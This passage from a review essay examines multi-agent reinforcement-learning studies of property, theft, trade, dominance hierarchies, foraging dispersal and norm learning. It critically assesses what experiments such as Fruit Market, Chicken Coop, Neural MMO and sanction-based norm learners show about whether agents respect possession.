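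In Inside Out, agents with memory but no second network reached an average training reward of 63.5. With the second network, they reached 76.5, a statistically significant difference over ten training runs. Vargas and colleagues noticed that MAPS tended to produce unusually high results in some runs. For comparison, they list a reward of 80.3, plus or minus 48, for ACB, the improved version of A3C that Agapiou and colleagues used in 2022.

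The MAPS agents trained for 1.5 million steps, whereas Agapiou and colleagues trained theirs for a billion. The averages are still close, which suggests that agents can learn most of what earns reward in Inside Out quite early, presumably to find gray walls and paint them. It is less clear what they learn in the remaining steps. They might learn to keep stable borders, or they might learn to attack. Learning to attack could help explain why the ACB results varied so much.

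The MAPS scores come from training, so they don't show whether the agents' borders would hold against unfamiliar players. Better monitoring may have helped the agents negotiate with their neighbors, as the researchers hoped, but it may also have helped them move through the maze. The second network improved scores in several tasks without other agents, including two single-player video games, so a general improvement in learning is the simpler explanation.

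## Carried goods: ownership set by the rules, and theft where it is not

Food or wood that an agent carries moves with it, unlike the walls it owns in the Territory games. Whether other agents can take these goods depends on which actions the designers included. In some simulated worlds, no action removes goods from another agent's inventory. In others, agents trade by putting goods on the ground, where anyone can pick them up.

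### A market with no way to steal

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in a game called Fruit Market, where ten players produce and eat apples and bananas for 1,000 steps. Five are Apple Farmers, which harvest an apple tree immediately but have only a 5 percent chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. An Apple Farmer earns 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The five Banana Farmers have the opposite abilities and tastes, so either kind of farmer earns 7 more points by trading a fruit it grows easily for one of the other kind and eating that instead.

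Players trade by advertising an offer, such as one apple for two bananas, to everyone within four squares. When two players in range have offers that satisfy each other, the game moves the fruit between their inventories in a single step. A player can't offer fruit it doesn't have or take the other's fruit without handing over its own, and no other action can remove fruit from another player's inventory. The rules also protect a tree while a farmer stands on it, because two players can't occupy the same square. Once the farmer leaves, anyone can use the tree.

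Johanson and colleagues trained sixteen agents with V-MPO and drew ten of them at random for each episode. The agents learned to produce the fruit they were good at and swap it. They first traded one apple for one banana, and later three for three. Apple and banana farmers each earned about 1,000 points per episode. On maps where prices differed between regions, some agents became merchants that bought fruit where it was cheap and carried it to where it was expensive. They could do this safely, even though their offers revealed some of what they were carrying, because other agents could not rob them.

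Protection from theft was not enough to produce trade. Agents trained with A2C, an older algorithm, never learned to trade in this game, and half of them never scored above −970, the score of an agent that stands still and starves. Protection also didn't guarantee equal terms. When the researchers added an action for accepting the best nearby offer, Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 points and Apple Farmers just over 1,000, although the game favored neither.

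In two other versions, the researchers replaced offers with a simpler action, either dropping fruit on the ground or handing it to the nearest player. In both, a partner could keep the fruit and give nothing back. The agents tried these actions briefly and then stopped. Johanson and colleagues point out that an agent that has just dropped a fruit does best in the short run by picking it up again and eating it. Exchange never got started, so there was almost nothing to steal, and the experiment can't show whether agents would have left one another's fruit alone. The absence of theft in the main version is even less informative, because theft was impossible there.

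Other games also allow only the holder to part with its goods, so they can't show whether agents respect possession. For example, Guo and colleagues' SocialJax suite includes a game in which the tokens an agent is carrying triple in number when it gives them away. Such a game can show whether agents are generous or trust one another to give something back.

### Houses as barriers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) gives agents possessions that others cannot take, but also lets agents obstruct one another. Four agents gather wood and stone on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent can turn one unit of each into a house, earning between 11 and 22 coins depending on the agent's skill. No other agent can walk onto the house's square for the rest of the episode. Agents sell wood and stone through a central market, which matches buyers with sellers anywhere on the map.

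Only taxes take anything from an agent without its consent. Every 100 steps, a simulated government collects part of each agent's income and divides the revenue equally. Under some tax schedules, high earners learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which lowered their total tax.

The agents also learned to specialize. The least skilled builders gathered materials and sold them, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. A later paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reported similar specialization. On some of its maps, water kept some agents away from the richest resources, so the designers had decided in advance who could gather there.

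In the 2020 game, agents couldn't build houses on the squares where wood and stone appear, but they could have claimed those resources by building around the squares to block access. Zheng and colleagues report that the trained agents did not learn to block others, whereas people who played a modified version often did. The researchers suggest that the trained agents could profit from trade and had no reason to waste time on barriers.

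This is plausible, although building a barrier is less of a sacrifice than it seems. A house earns its builder the same amount wherever it stands, so the main drawbacks are the walk to the right place and any trade lost with the agents on the other side. The comparison with people is also difficult to interpret, because they couldn't trade and had no penalty for moving or gathering, which gave them more reason to block and less to lose by it. In any case, nobody owned the wood and stone before gathering it, so an agent that left the path open was giving up a monopoly rather than respecting someone else's claim.

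### Trading by putting food on the ground

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a Trading Game in which nobody can take food that an agent is carrying, but anyone can pick up food from the ground. To trade, agents therefore have to give up the protection of carrying their food for a moment. Four agents live on a grid with a patch of fruit in each left corner and a patch of greens in each right corner. Every patch holds five units a day. At each step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of each food it has. It earns 0.1 points if it has one kind and 1 point if it has both.

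Night falls after 24 steps and lasts another 24. An agent in the dark loses up to 10 points per step, and the only fully safe place is a three-by-three area around a campfire in the middle of the map. An agent has time to empty one patch before nightfall, then spends the night beside the fire with the other three agents, with nothing to gather.

An agent can pick up all the fruit or all the greens on its square, or put down half a unit of either. Unlike the agents in the 2017 commons game, these have memory and can tell one another apart. They can also see what the others are carrying. Food on the ground has no mark showing who put it there, so an agent would have to remember.

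Garbus and Pollack ran the main version five times. In four of the runs, for about the first 55,000 training iterations, the agents ate only what they had gathered themselves. They then began to trade in two fixed pairs. The partners stand on neighboring squares and each puts down half a unit. They then change places and pick up what the other left. Garbus and Pollack call this "drop-swap". By the end of training, each pair exchanged about 1.5 units of fruit for 1.5 units of greens per night. This was close to the practical maximum, since agents eat some of their food on the way to the fire.

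To find out what the campfire contributed, the researchers varied the penalty for darkness, with five runs at each level. With a maximum penalty of 3 points instead of 10, agents stayed out at night to gather both foods for themselves. They traded less and earned less in total. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped surplus food that others picked up, but they rarely got anything in return.

Garbus and Pollack conclude that agents need long, idle meetings with the same partners before accidental gifts can turn into exchange. That would help explain why dropping fruit failed in Fruit Market, where agents moved freely around a larger map and met different players in each episode. But the heavy penalty also means that gathering both foods alone is not worthwhile. Because the researchers changed both conditions at once, their experiment doesn't show how much the gathering place contributed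 by itself.

### Cheating partners and thieving outsiders

Garbus and Pollack then took control of one agent at a time and made it cheat its partner. In some tests, it put food down, waited for the partner to do the same, and then took its own food back before going for the partner's. In others, it went for the partner's food without offering anything. In all eight pairs from the four runs, the partner took its offer back in time, so the cheat never got free food. The distance between partners makes this possible, which is probably why the agents never traded on a single square, although that would have been simpler.

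The food the partners defended was worth few points to them. An agent that loses half a unit runs out five steps sooner, which lowers its total reward by at most 0.5 points. Half a unit of the food it lacks raises its reward per step from 0.1 to 1 for five steps, a gain of 4.5 points. Garbus and Pollack infer that an agent guards its food mainly because this gives its partner a reason to offer something in return.

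On these numbers, partners also have little reason to cheat. An agent that takes its partner's half unit and keeps its own gains at most 0.5 points more than it would from a fair swap. Each pair makes about three swaps a night, so if the partner refuses to trade again until the next night, the cheat loses far more than it gained. Fair exchange between partners therefore doesn't require any respect for possession.

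An outsider can steal from a pair without losing any trade with them. The researchers steered an agent from one pair to interfere with another, and intercepted food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the outsider, while others refused to start trading when it stood next to them. Some stopped trading after the first theft, and some guarded against one outsider but let another take their food.

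The figure of seven out of eight measures how vulnerable the pairs were to a determined human player. Garbus and Pollack do not report how often the trained agents stole. Theft can't have been common once trade was established, because the pairs were exchanging nearly as much as they usefully could. The researchers suggest that outsiders with partners of their own earn more by trading than by stealing. If so, they leave the other pair's food alone because stealing would earn them less, and they might start stealing if they lost their partners.

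Many of the agents had also learned to trade only with a particular partner. When the researchers kept the usual partners away from the fire, some of the remaining agents traded nearly the normal amount with a member of the other pair. Others exchanged half a unit, and many exchanged nothing. The two pairs had trained together from the start, so the agents would probably trade no more with one they had never met.

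### What "tolerated theft" meant

Anthropologists call it tolerated theft when an owner lets others take food that is not worth defending. Garbus and Pollack apply the term to their fifth run, in which the agents did not form two pairs. The purple agent gathered both foods for itself, the blue and orange agents shared a fruit patch, and the pink agent had a whole patch of greens. At the fire, the pink agent put down some greens and moved toward the blue agent. The orange agent went to collect the greens, which left the pink and blue agents free to trade. This happened in every test of the fully trained agents.

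The researchers then took control of the pink agent and withheld the greens. This time, when the blue agent put down fruit for the trade, the orange agent moved onto that square, where it could pick up the fruit before the pink agent arrived. Tolerated theft also emerged in three of ten further runs, in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

"Theft" is a loose description, because the pink agent puts the greens down before anyone tries to take them. This is closer to bribing a troublemaker to stay away. The bribe is worthwhile because it avoids a missed exchange, not a fight, since no agent in this game can fight. The orange agent's reaction is also the study's best evidence on whether agents respect possession, and it suggests that they do not. When the bribe stopped, the orange agent went for food that another agent had put down for someone else. This is one agent in one run,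 though, and the owner was standing nearby.

The study doesn't show how agents treat food whose owner can't protect it, because the researchers always controlled the thief in the tests of cheating. To test whether agents respect ownership, they could make one agent put down half a unit by the fire, hold that agent far away, much as they did with the absent partners, and see whether another agent that lacked the food took it. The researchers' account of training suggests that most agents would, since they expect selfish agents to learn early to pick up whatever others drop.

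### Crops that anyone can harvest

A farmer takes a similar risk for much longer, because its crop has to stay in the ground until it ripens. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) puts learning agents in a world with a rewarding but uncommon plant, a weed that crowds it out, and a wild plant that offers a small reward for no work. Agents can carry seeds and water to a good spot and remove the weeds. The rules give the farmer no special right to the harvest and no way to exclude others.

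Agents learned to farm when wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to future rewards, but only in groups of up to about five. Hamon and colleagues attribute this limit to cheaters, which eat the crop without helping to grow it. The limit rose to about ten when agents began each episode where they had finished the last one. An agent that stays beside its crop may reach more of the harvest first, but the researchers did not test this.

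Farming also became established in larger populations when the researchers let successful agents multiply. An agent whose reward passed a threshold produced a copy with the same policy, and agents with very low rewards died. The population could grow to a maximum of 32. Hamon and colleagues describe this copying as a firewall against cheaters, even though successful cheaters could multiply the same way.

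Copying may have helped mainly because a copy already knows how to farm, whereas every agent in the earlier groups had to learn by trial and error while the others were learning too. The recovery therefore doesn't show that agents stopped taking one another's crops. To find out whether they did, the researchers would have to record who planted each crop and who ate it.

Some other recent simulations include an explicit action for stealing, but their agents did not learn by reinforcement in those worlds. *Emergence World* (2026) gives its agents a tool for stealing credits so that researchers can see whether they use it. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), small programs evolve by competing for energy. A program gains by stealing no matter what its partner does, but each theft destroys part of the energy.

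In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), the payoffs can obscure why an agent refrains from stealing. The language-model agents can gather one unit of a resource or try to steal one from another agent, which succeeds 40 percent of the time. When a resource is within reach, gathering therefore yields two and a half times as much on average, so an agent that never steals may just be choosing the action with the higher yield. An agent that does steal may be doing so mainly to hold back a rival, because the game repeatedly eliminates agents according to their rank.

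## Rank and distance as other ways to avoid fights

Agents can stop fighting over resources without any rule about who came first. They may learn to yield to particular individuals, as hens do in a pecking order, or they may stay far enough apart that they seldom want the same food. A researcher counting fights or mapping movements can mistake either outcome for ownership.

### A pecking order among six learners

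Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents on a game called Chicken Coop. Each episode pairs the agents at random for one round of Chicken, a close relative of the Hawk-Dove game. If one agent plays hawk and the other dove, the hawk gains 5 points and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 points each. The game has no map and nothing to hold, so no agent can own anything.

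An agent observes only its opponent's index number, from 0 to 5. The number doesn't indicate strength, since all six agents have the same actions and payoffs. Each agent has its own neural network and learns from its own score through PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Settling which agent yields raises the pair's average score. If neither agent could predict the other, each would play hawk 5 times in 13 at the symmetrical equilibrium. They would fight in about 15 percent of their meetings and lose an average of 0.77 points each per meeting. In a settled pair, the dominant agent gains 5 points and the subordinate loses 2, an average gain of 1.5 points per agent. The subordinate does worse than it would in an unsettled pair, but it can't improve its score by refusing to yield while the dominant agent keeps playing hawk, because it would lose 10 points in a fight instead of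 2.

Rachum and colleagues measure an agent's aggressiveness toward another as the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk. They call the difference between two agents' aggressiveness toward each other "rapport", and count a rapport above 0.55 as a dominance relationship. The 300 groups they trained settled into 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three groups, so which agent ended up on top was evidently arbitrary.

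Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin flip had decided each of the 15 pairs in a group, only about 2 percent of groups would have formed a ranking without cycles. A likely explanation is that an agent that has won by playing hawk against some opponents becomes more inclined to play hawk against the rest. Leimar and McNamara describe a similar "winner effect" in animals, along with a matching effect of losing. Rachum and colleagues did not test whether such an effect caused the rankings.

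Among animals, rank usually depends partly on strength. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, also model individuals that learn by reinforcement whom to challenge, but in their model the rewards and penalties depend on relative fighting ability. Chicken Coop shows that a ranking can form even when agents don't differ in fighting ability.

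### How newcomers inherit a rank

Rachum and colleagues tested whether agents needed to recognize one another by replacing the opponent's number with a random one in some episodes. The more often agents saw the correct number, the higher their rapport. Agents that can't recognize opponents could still settle into fixed roles. With these payoffs, for example, two could always play hawk and four always play dove, and none would gain by switching alone. But the two hawks would fight every time they met, which a full ranking avoids.

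The researchers then moved some trained agents into groups with untrained ones. Each newcomer took the index number of an agent from the old group. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers reproduced the old relationships among themselves with a median fidelity of 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

The experienced agents still played hawk against the numbers they had dominated and dove against the numbers they had yielded to, whichever network now held the number. A newcomer that played hawk therefore gained points if its number ranked high and usually lost 10 if it ranked low. Rachum and colleagues regard these losses as punishment that enforces the hierarchy. The newcomers must also have applied what they learned to each other, since no experienced agent takes part when two newcomers meet.

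The rankings were stable at the low learning rate used in the main experiment. In preliminary trials with higher learning rates, agents held one rank for a while and then moved to another. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one learning algorithm and that high rank has no disadvantages in their game. They compare the hierarchies with those of captive mice and find that the top and bottom ranks are the clearest in both, but they chose the learning rate that made the agents' hierarchies look most like those of the mice, so the match is weak evidence.

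### Yielding to an individual or to a holder

A Bourgeois player yields to whoever holds the resource, while a Chicken Coop agent yields to a particular opponent. Suppose A outranks B and they meet at a patch of food that one of them already holds.

| What agents defer to | A holds the patch, B arrives | B holds the patch, A arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | A keeps it | A takes it |
| Possession | A keeps it | B keeps it |

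The two rules predict different outcomes only in the right-hand column, where the subordinate agent arrives first. If dominant agents usually reach the good patches first, a researcher may see hundreds of peaceful encounters without learning which rule the agents follow. Kummer's baboon experiment included both cases, so rank can't explain its result.

Possession and rank rules also divide the resource differently. With the Chicken Coop payoffs, two agents that each hold the resource half the time would both average 1.5 points under a possession rule, whereas under a rank rule one would average 5 and the other −2. A possession rule can also work between strangers, while rank requires either past meetings or a visible badge.

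*Niching Agents in The Core* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind with agents that evolved by fighting in four quadrants of a map, each built differently. Sixteen agents native to each quadrant fought 16 from a neighboring one. Agents from the two quadrants with fewer obstacles won both at home and away, so the outcome depended on which agents were fighting and not on which were at home.

Fixed roles can also form without agents recognizing each other if each agent only ever has one opponent. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two deep Q-networks to cross a grid on intersecting paths, with a large penalty for colliding and a small one for every step taken. One agent learned to go straight, and the other learned to wait or step aside. The agent that went straight was the one that had found the reward first during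 training. Like the early winners in the walled orchards of 2017, it was first in training, which is different from arriving first in an episode.

Language models can defer to rank because of a label alone. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of models rate movie reviews, see each other's ratings, and revise their own. When both were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the copy labeled a junior trainee moved toward its partner's rating in 59 percent of trials, and the copy labeled a senior expert did so in 24 percent. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and labeled the older model senior, each deferred about 75 percent of the time. The label therefore had an effect only when it didn't conflict with ability. Barkett assigned the ranks in the prompt, and the models had no resource to divide, so the experiment shows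 deference to status but not a hierarchy that settles competition.

### Foragers that spread out

Neural MMO is a simulated world modeled on online role-playing games, in which many agents forage at once. In the version that Suarez, Du and colleagues described in *Neural MMO* (2019), an agent earns one point for each step it stays alive and uses one unit of food and one of water. Water never runs out, but an agent that steps onto a forest tile gains 5 units of food and strips the tile, which then has a 2.5 percent chance of growing back at each step.

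A stripped tile takes an average of 40 steps to recover, so an agent needs about eight tiles to feed itself indefinitely. Two agents that depend on the same eight tiles will run short. Unlike a patch in the commons game, a tile always recovers, so an agent gains less from restraint than from finding tiles that nobody else is using.

Agents start at random points along the edge of the map. They can see whether another agent runs on the same network, but not which individual it is. On a fixed map, Suarez and colleagues found that agents covered more ground when more of them were present. The researchers also varied the number of separately trained networks, each controlling a group of agents. With one network, the agents tended to follow a single long route into the map, while with eight they took many shorter routes and the groups tended to use different regions.

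Suarez and colleagues suggest that agents can't outcompete copies of themselves, so each group seeks a region with enough food to support it. They show the separation in colored maps but don't give a measure of overlap. The groups separated from each other, but agents on the same network still shared a region. The researchers expect this separation only in a large, rich world where meeting others is unfavorable. When combat made some meetings worthwhile, the pattern became noisier. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020) add in *Neural MMO v1.3* that with 32 networks, the agents had run out of different ways to explore the map.

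In a later experiment, reported in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) turned combat off and trained agents for a day with three different limits on how many could be alive at once.

| Maximum number of agents | Average lifetime in steps | Average distance from starting point in squares |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

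Agents trained in small populations foraged only near their starting points, and they starved when the researchers put more of them on the map. Competition for food is a plausible reason why agents trained in larger populations learned to go farther, but agents that live longer also have more time to walk. Distance per step of life fell slightly as the population grew, from 0.086 to 0.068 squares. Learning was also unstable in the small populations, so their agents may have stayed close partly because they had learned less.

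The 2019 study has more direct evidence of avoidance. The researchers placed an imaginary second agent on each square an agent could see and recorded how the network's estimate of the first agent's survival changed. After only a few minutes of training, these estimates showed a bull's-eye pattern of avoidance around the agent.

### Why crowding can be enough

In ecology, one form of spacing without defense is the ideal free distribution, in which animals spread over patches in proportion to the food there, until none would eat more by moving. Suppose one patch has 500 units of food and another has 1,000. If 600 foragers share the poorer patch and 900 share the richer one, they get 0.83 and 1.11 units each, so some on the poorer patch would gain by leaving. With 500 on the poorer patch and 1,000 on the richer one, each gets one unit and none would gain by moving.

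In *Evolutionary Dispersal of Ecological Species via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Ahn (2024) gave learning foragers two patches, one with twice as much food as the other. The agents couldn't fight or claim anything, and each agent's reward was the food on its square divided by the number of agents there. On average, 2.08 times as many agents gathered on the richer patch, close to the predicted ratio of 2. But Choi and Ahn wrote the penalty for crowding directly into the reward, whereas Neural MMO agents had to learn it by going hungry.

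The same reasoning can explain why separately trained networks drift into different regions. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes a case where two learners specialize in the same niche and split its reward, while a third has a niche to itself. The weaker of the two competitors eventually moves to a less crowded niche, without any learner having to recognize that a niche belongs to anyone.

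Agents can spread out in close proportion to the available food without learning. Wilkerson (2026), in *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation*, simulated 200 foragers that wander at random, draw neighbors toward any food they touch, and stop recruiting when an area becomes crowded. Wilkerson compared the number of foragers in each patch with the patch's richness, where a slope of 1 means exact proportion. The swarm's slope was 0.99 where food was scarce and 1.02 where it was clustered, compared with 0.69 to 0.97 for agents trained with variants of PPO. The trained agents still harvested more where food was scarce.

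In this swarm, the match depended more on recruited agents heading toward the food than on the crowding rule. In a related test, the slope dropped to almost zero when recruits no longer headed toward the food, but fell only from 1.14 to 0.95 without the crowding rule. Richer patches attracted more agents because agents found them more often. Wilkerson cautions that the swarm reaches the right overall proportions but not an exact equilibrium, and that the comparison covers only two kinds of food distribution.

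Competing agents sometimes move closer together. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), learning agents that could see one another but never the food formed groups. Staying close was useful because another agent's recent success was the only clue to where food might be.

Recent experiments with language models also produced spatial separation without a rule about prior claims. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes agents that split into two populations because the food was concentrated in two places. In one of the programs that language models wrote for Gallego, the borders shift as agents move, so an agent that walks away loses its old territory at once. When the models received less detailed feedback, they wrote simpler programs that divided the map into strips and wasted actions on combat.

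### Familiar opponents or room to leave

A ranking is easiest to learn in a small group whose members can tell one another apart. Six agents form only 15 pairs, and in Chicken Coop each pair meets about 100 times between network updates. A group of 128 agents has 8,128 pairs. The agents in the 2017 commons game couldn't have formed such a ranking because their rivals all looked the same.

Neural MMO now supports trade and assigned tasks, and up to 128 agents took part in each game of its 2023 competition. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that one of the two winning entries removed other agents' identities from its network's input as useless. The entry completed about 25 percent of its tasks, compared with 6 percent for the organizers' baseline. Agents could evidently do well without knowing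 whom they were facing, but the competition did not test whether knowing would have reduced fighting.

Dispersal works best when agents can find food elsewhere and gain little from attacking. Without spare space, a stable division needs other support, such as the walls that already partition Rooms. But space alone doesn't prevent fights. In the 2021 version of Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues also trained agents with combat turned on, using maps of 128 by 128 squares with up to 256 agents and maps of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with up to 1,024 agents. The larger maps had 16 times as much space per agent, yet the average agent there still killed about one other. It traveled only 3.3 squares from its starting point, compared with 10.2 for agents that couldn't fight.

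## Agents that learn property rules from punishment

In the 2017 commons game, agents zapped rivals to get more apples for themselves. People also punish strangers who have taken nothing from them, for example by scolding someone who jumps a queue. If agents learned to do this, an owner could leave its patch unguarded, because other agents would have a reason not to steal when any witness might punish them.

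Researchers have built some agents that learn rules from punishment and others that infer them by watching. Most of the rules concern food, work or movement. The only experiment with an explicit rule about property involved no punishment, but the others show what agents would need in order to learn such a rule from one another.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put eight agents at a time into a world with plenty of berries, each worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, further berries are worth only 1 point to it. By then it has eaten many others, so it is hard for the agent to learn which berry poisoned it.

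Agents can also zap each other with a beam, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In two versions of the game, an agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked by a color change that the other agents can see but it can't. An agent that zaps a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20. One version forbids only the pink berry, and the other also forbids a harmless berry.

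Agents earn points for punishing but not for obeying. Apart from the poison's effects, an agent that eats a forbidden berry gains 4 points and risks losing 35, so eating it raises the agent's expected score only if the chance of punishment is below about 11 percent.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo against it, and the group eventually earned more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. Adding the pointless taboo raised the group's reward further in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learned. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then became better at catching marked ones, and only after that ate fewer forbidden berries. Enforcing any taboo takes the same chasing and aiming skills, so a second taboo gives agents more practice at enforcement, but they have to learn to avoid each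 forbidden berry separately.

Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker and not statistically significant with two (−0.39).

Köster and colleagues mention respect for others' property as an example of a beneficial norm, but a property rule would be harder to learn than the taboos in their game. The taboo on pink berries applies to every agent, whereas a property rule forbids an apple to one agent and allows it to another. The game also automatically marks every agent that breaks a taboo. To detect theft, the game or the witnesses would have to keep track of who owned what.

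### Punishing what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the fixed taboos. Their agents learn what counts as an offense from whom the group zaps. The training signal works as follows:

1. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the game records whether it fires. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
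2. All agents receive these records, each with the image that the potential shooter saw just before choosing.
3. Each agent trains a second network, called a classifier, to predict from such an image whether the shooter will fire.
4. When an agent zaps another, it gets a bonus if its own classifier puts the probability of firing at 0.5 or more, and a penalty twice as large if the probability is lower. If it holds fire, it gets neither.
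5. The agent learns to maximize its ordinary reward plus these bonuses and penalties. Its policy also receives the classifier's prediction as an input.

The classifier's output can exceed the 0.5 threshold for behavior that agents rarely zap, because the researchers draw 32 cases of firing and 1,024 of holding fire from each batch and give the two groups equal total weight. Suppose gray and red agents come within range equally often, and the others fire at 4 percent of the gray ones and 1 percent of the red ones. A classifier that fits these records well would output 0.62 for gray and 0.28 for red. Agents would then get a bonus for zapping gray agents and be penalized for zapping red ones, although they had left both alone at least 96 percent of the time. A slight, accidental habit can therefore grow into a rule, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect.

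As in the berry game, agents receive no direct reward for obedience. An agent learns to obey because a first zap freezes it for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterward removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

The researchers used two games in which a group does well only if its members work toward the same goal. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents can replant berries in red, green or blue, and berries of each color grow faster the more of that color there are. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. In a version of Clean Up, apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, an agent's color shows which work it did last, and gray usually means it has been eating without working.

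The baseline was the same A3C learner without the classifier or the bonuses. Over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up, groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more on average. They zapped about as often as the baseline groups in the first game and more often in the second, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they zapped rather than from less punishment. In Allelopathic Harvest, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Agents that learned only from zaps they had witnessed still beat the baseline in Clean Up but earned less than agents with public records.

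Vinitsky and colleagues did not test a property rule, and their classifier would struggle to learn one because its input is a single image. In the Territory games, for example, it could not distinguish a thief beside a stolen wall from an owner beside its own. It would need a visible mark on thieves or a record of earlier events. The researchers suggest using short video clips so that agents can learn a wider range of rules.

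Visible marks are also unreliable when agents can manipulate them. In an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents learned to recolor berries rapidly to avoid looking like free riders. The designers then changed the game so that agents turned gray less often once most berries were one color.

### Inferring a border from restraint

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, did include property. Their agents are planners that already have a model of how their world works, so they don't learn by trial and error as the others do, but they do learn which rules the group follows. Their game combines an orchard, a river that needs cleaning, and colored areas that mark each agent's territory. The colors have no physical effect, so any agent can enter another's territory and eat there, and nobody punishes it for doing so.

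The researchers gave the agents a list of 68 possible rules, ten of which concern property. One forbids an agent from stepping onto any square outside its own territory. Another forbids this only if the square holds an apple, and the other eight also depend on how many apples are nearby. The experienced agents in the main experiment follow five rules, including the one against taking apples from another agent's territory.

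A learner assumes that the other agents pursue their own reward while obeying a shared set of rules. If an agent passes up an easy apple, a rule might explain why. For each candidate rule, the learner calculates how likely the observed action would be if that rule were in force, then updates its belief using Bayes' theorem. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to its value, so agents usually choose better actions but sometimes worse ones.

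Suppose agent A stands beside a ripe apple in B's territory and can either eat it or turn away. An apple is worth 1 point, and the model subtracts 1 point for breaking a rule. This example leaves out later rewards and the small penalty for moving. Without a property rule, eating is worth 1 and turning away 0, so A turns away with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or 0.27. With the rule, both actions are worth 0, so the probability is 0.5. Turning away is therefore 1.86 times as likely if the rule exists.

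The learner starts with a 5 percent belief in the rule, or odds of 1 to 19. Each time it sees an agent turn away, it multiplies the odds by 1.86. It starts to obey once its belief reaches 95 percent.

| What the learner has seen | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| 1 agent turning away | 9% |
| 5 agents turning away | 54% |
| 9 agents turning away | 93% |
| 10 agents turning away | 96% |
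| 10 turning away, then 1 theft | 94.7% |

In this example, a single theft takes the learner just below its threshold, and it stops obeying until it sees another act of restraint.

In one experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents and acquired most of their five rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from punishment by trial and error need millions of steps. The group also earned more and lost fewer apple patches than a group that followed no rules, although cleaning the river probably accounts for much of the gain.

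The learner also adopted many rules that nobody followed. After 300 steps it had learned 83 percent of the real rules on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it had adopted were real. In one case it inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty. The other agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty, so the learner never saw an agent move then. A learner might similarly infer a property rule from watching foragers that keep apart only to avoid crowding, if the map happened to show borders between them.

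Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran groups of three learners without any experienced agents. Each learner repeatedly drew a set of rules at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and followed them for 15 steps while the others watched. The rules against entering another's territory and against taking apples there each took hold in about four of 13 runs. A rule against moving while facing west took hold just as often, and one against moving while facing east took hold more often. A group can evidently arrive at a shared property rule without punishment, but this process doesn't favor property rules over pointless ones.

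### How much the designers put in

One could reasonably object that these agents follow rules because their designers built them to. The objection is strongest for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, which lose a point whenever they break a rule they believe in. An apple is also worth a point, so an agent that is certain of the property rule gives up no reward by leaving a neighbor's apples alone. It would leave them alone even when the owner is absent, because the rule depends only on whose territory the square is in. This looks like respect for a claim only if one counts apples rather than the reward the agent is maximizing. The designers also create the claim itself by assigning the territories.

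The objection has less force against the two experiments with punishment, because those agents had to learn to obey. The designers did give them a reason to punish. Without it, self-interested agents would have no reason to chase an offender that had not harmed them, particularly when firing a shot loses the shooter 20 points.

The common reply that the agents still learn which rule prevails is true of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups, which settled on different colors under the same conditions, and of the learners that started without experienced agents. It isn't true of the berry taboos. In an earlier version of that study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the researchers acknowledge that they did not model how the rules emerge.

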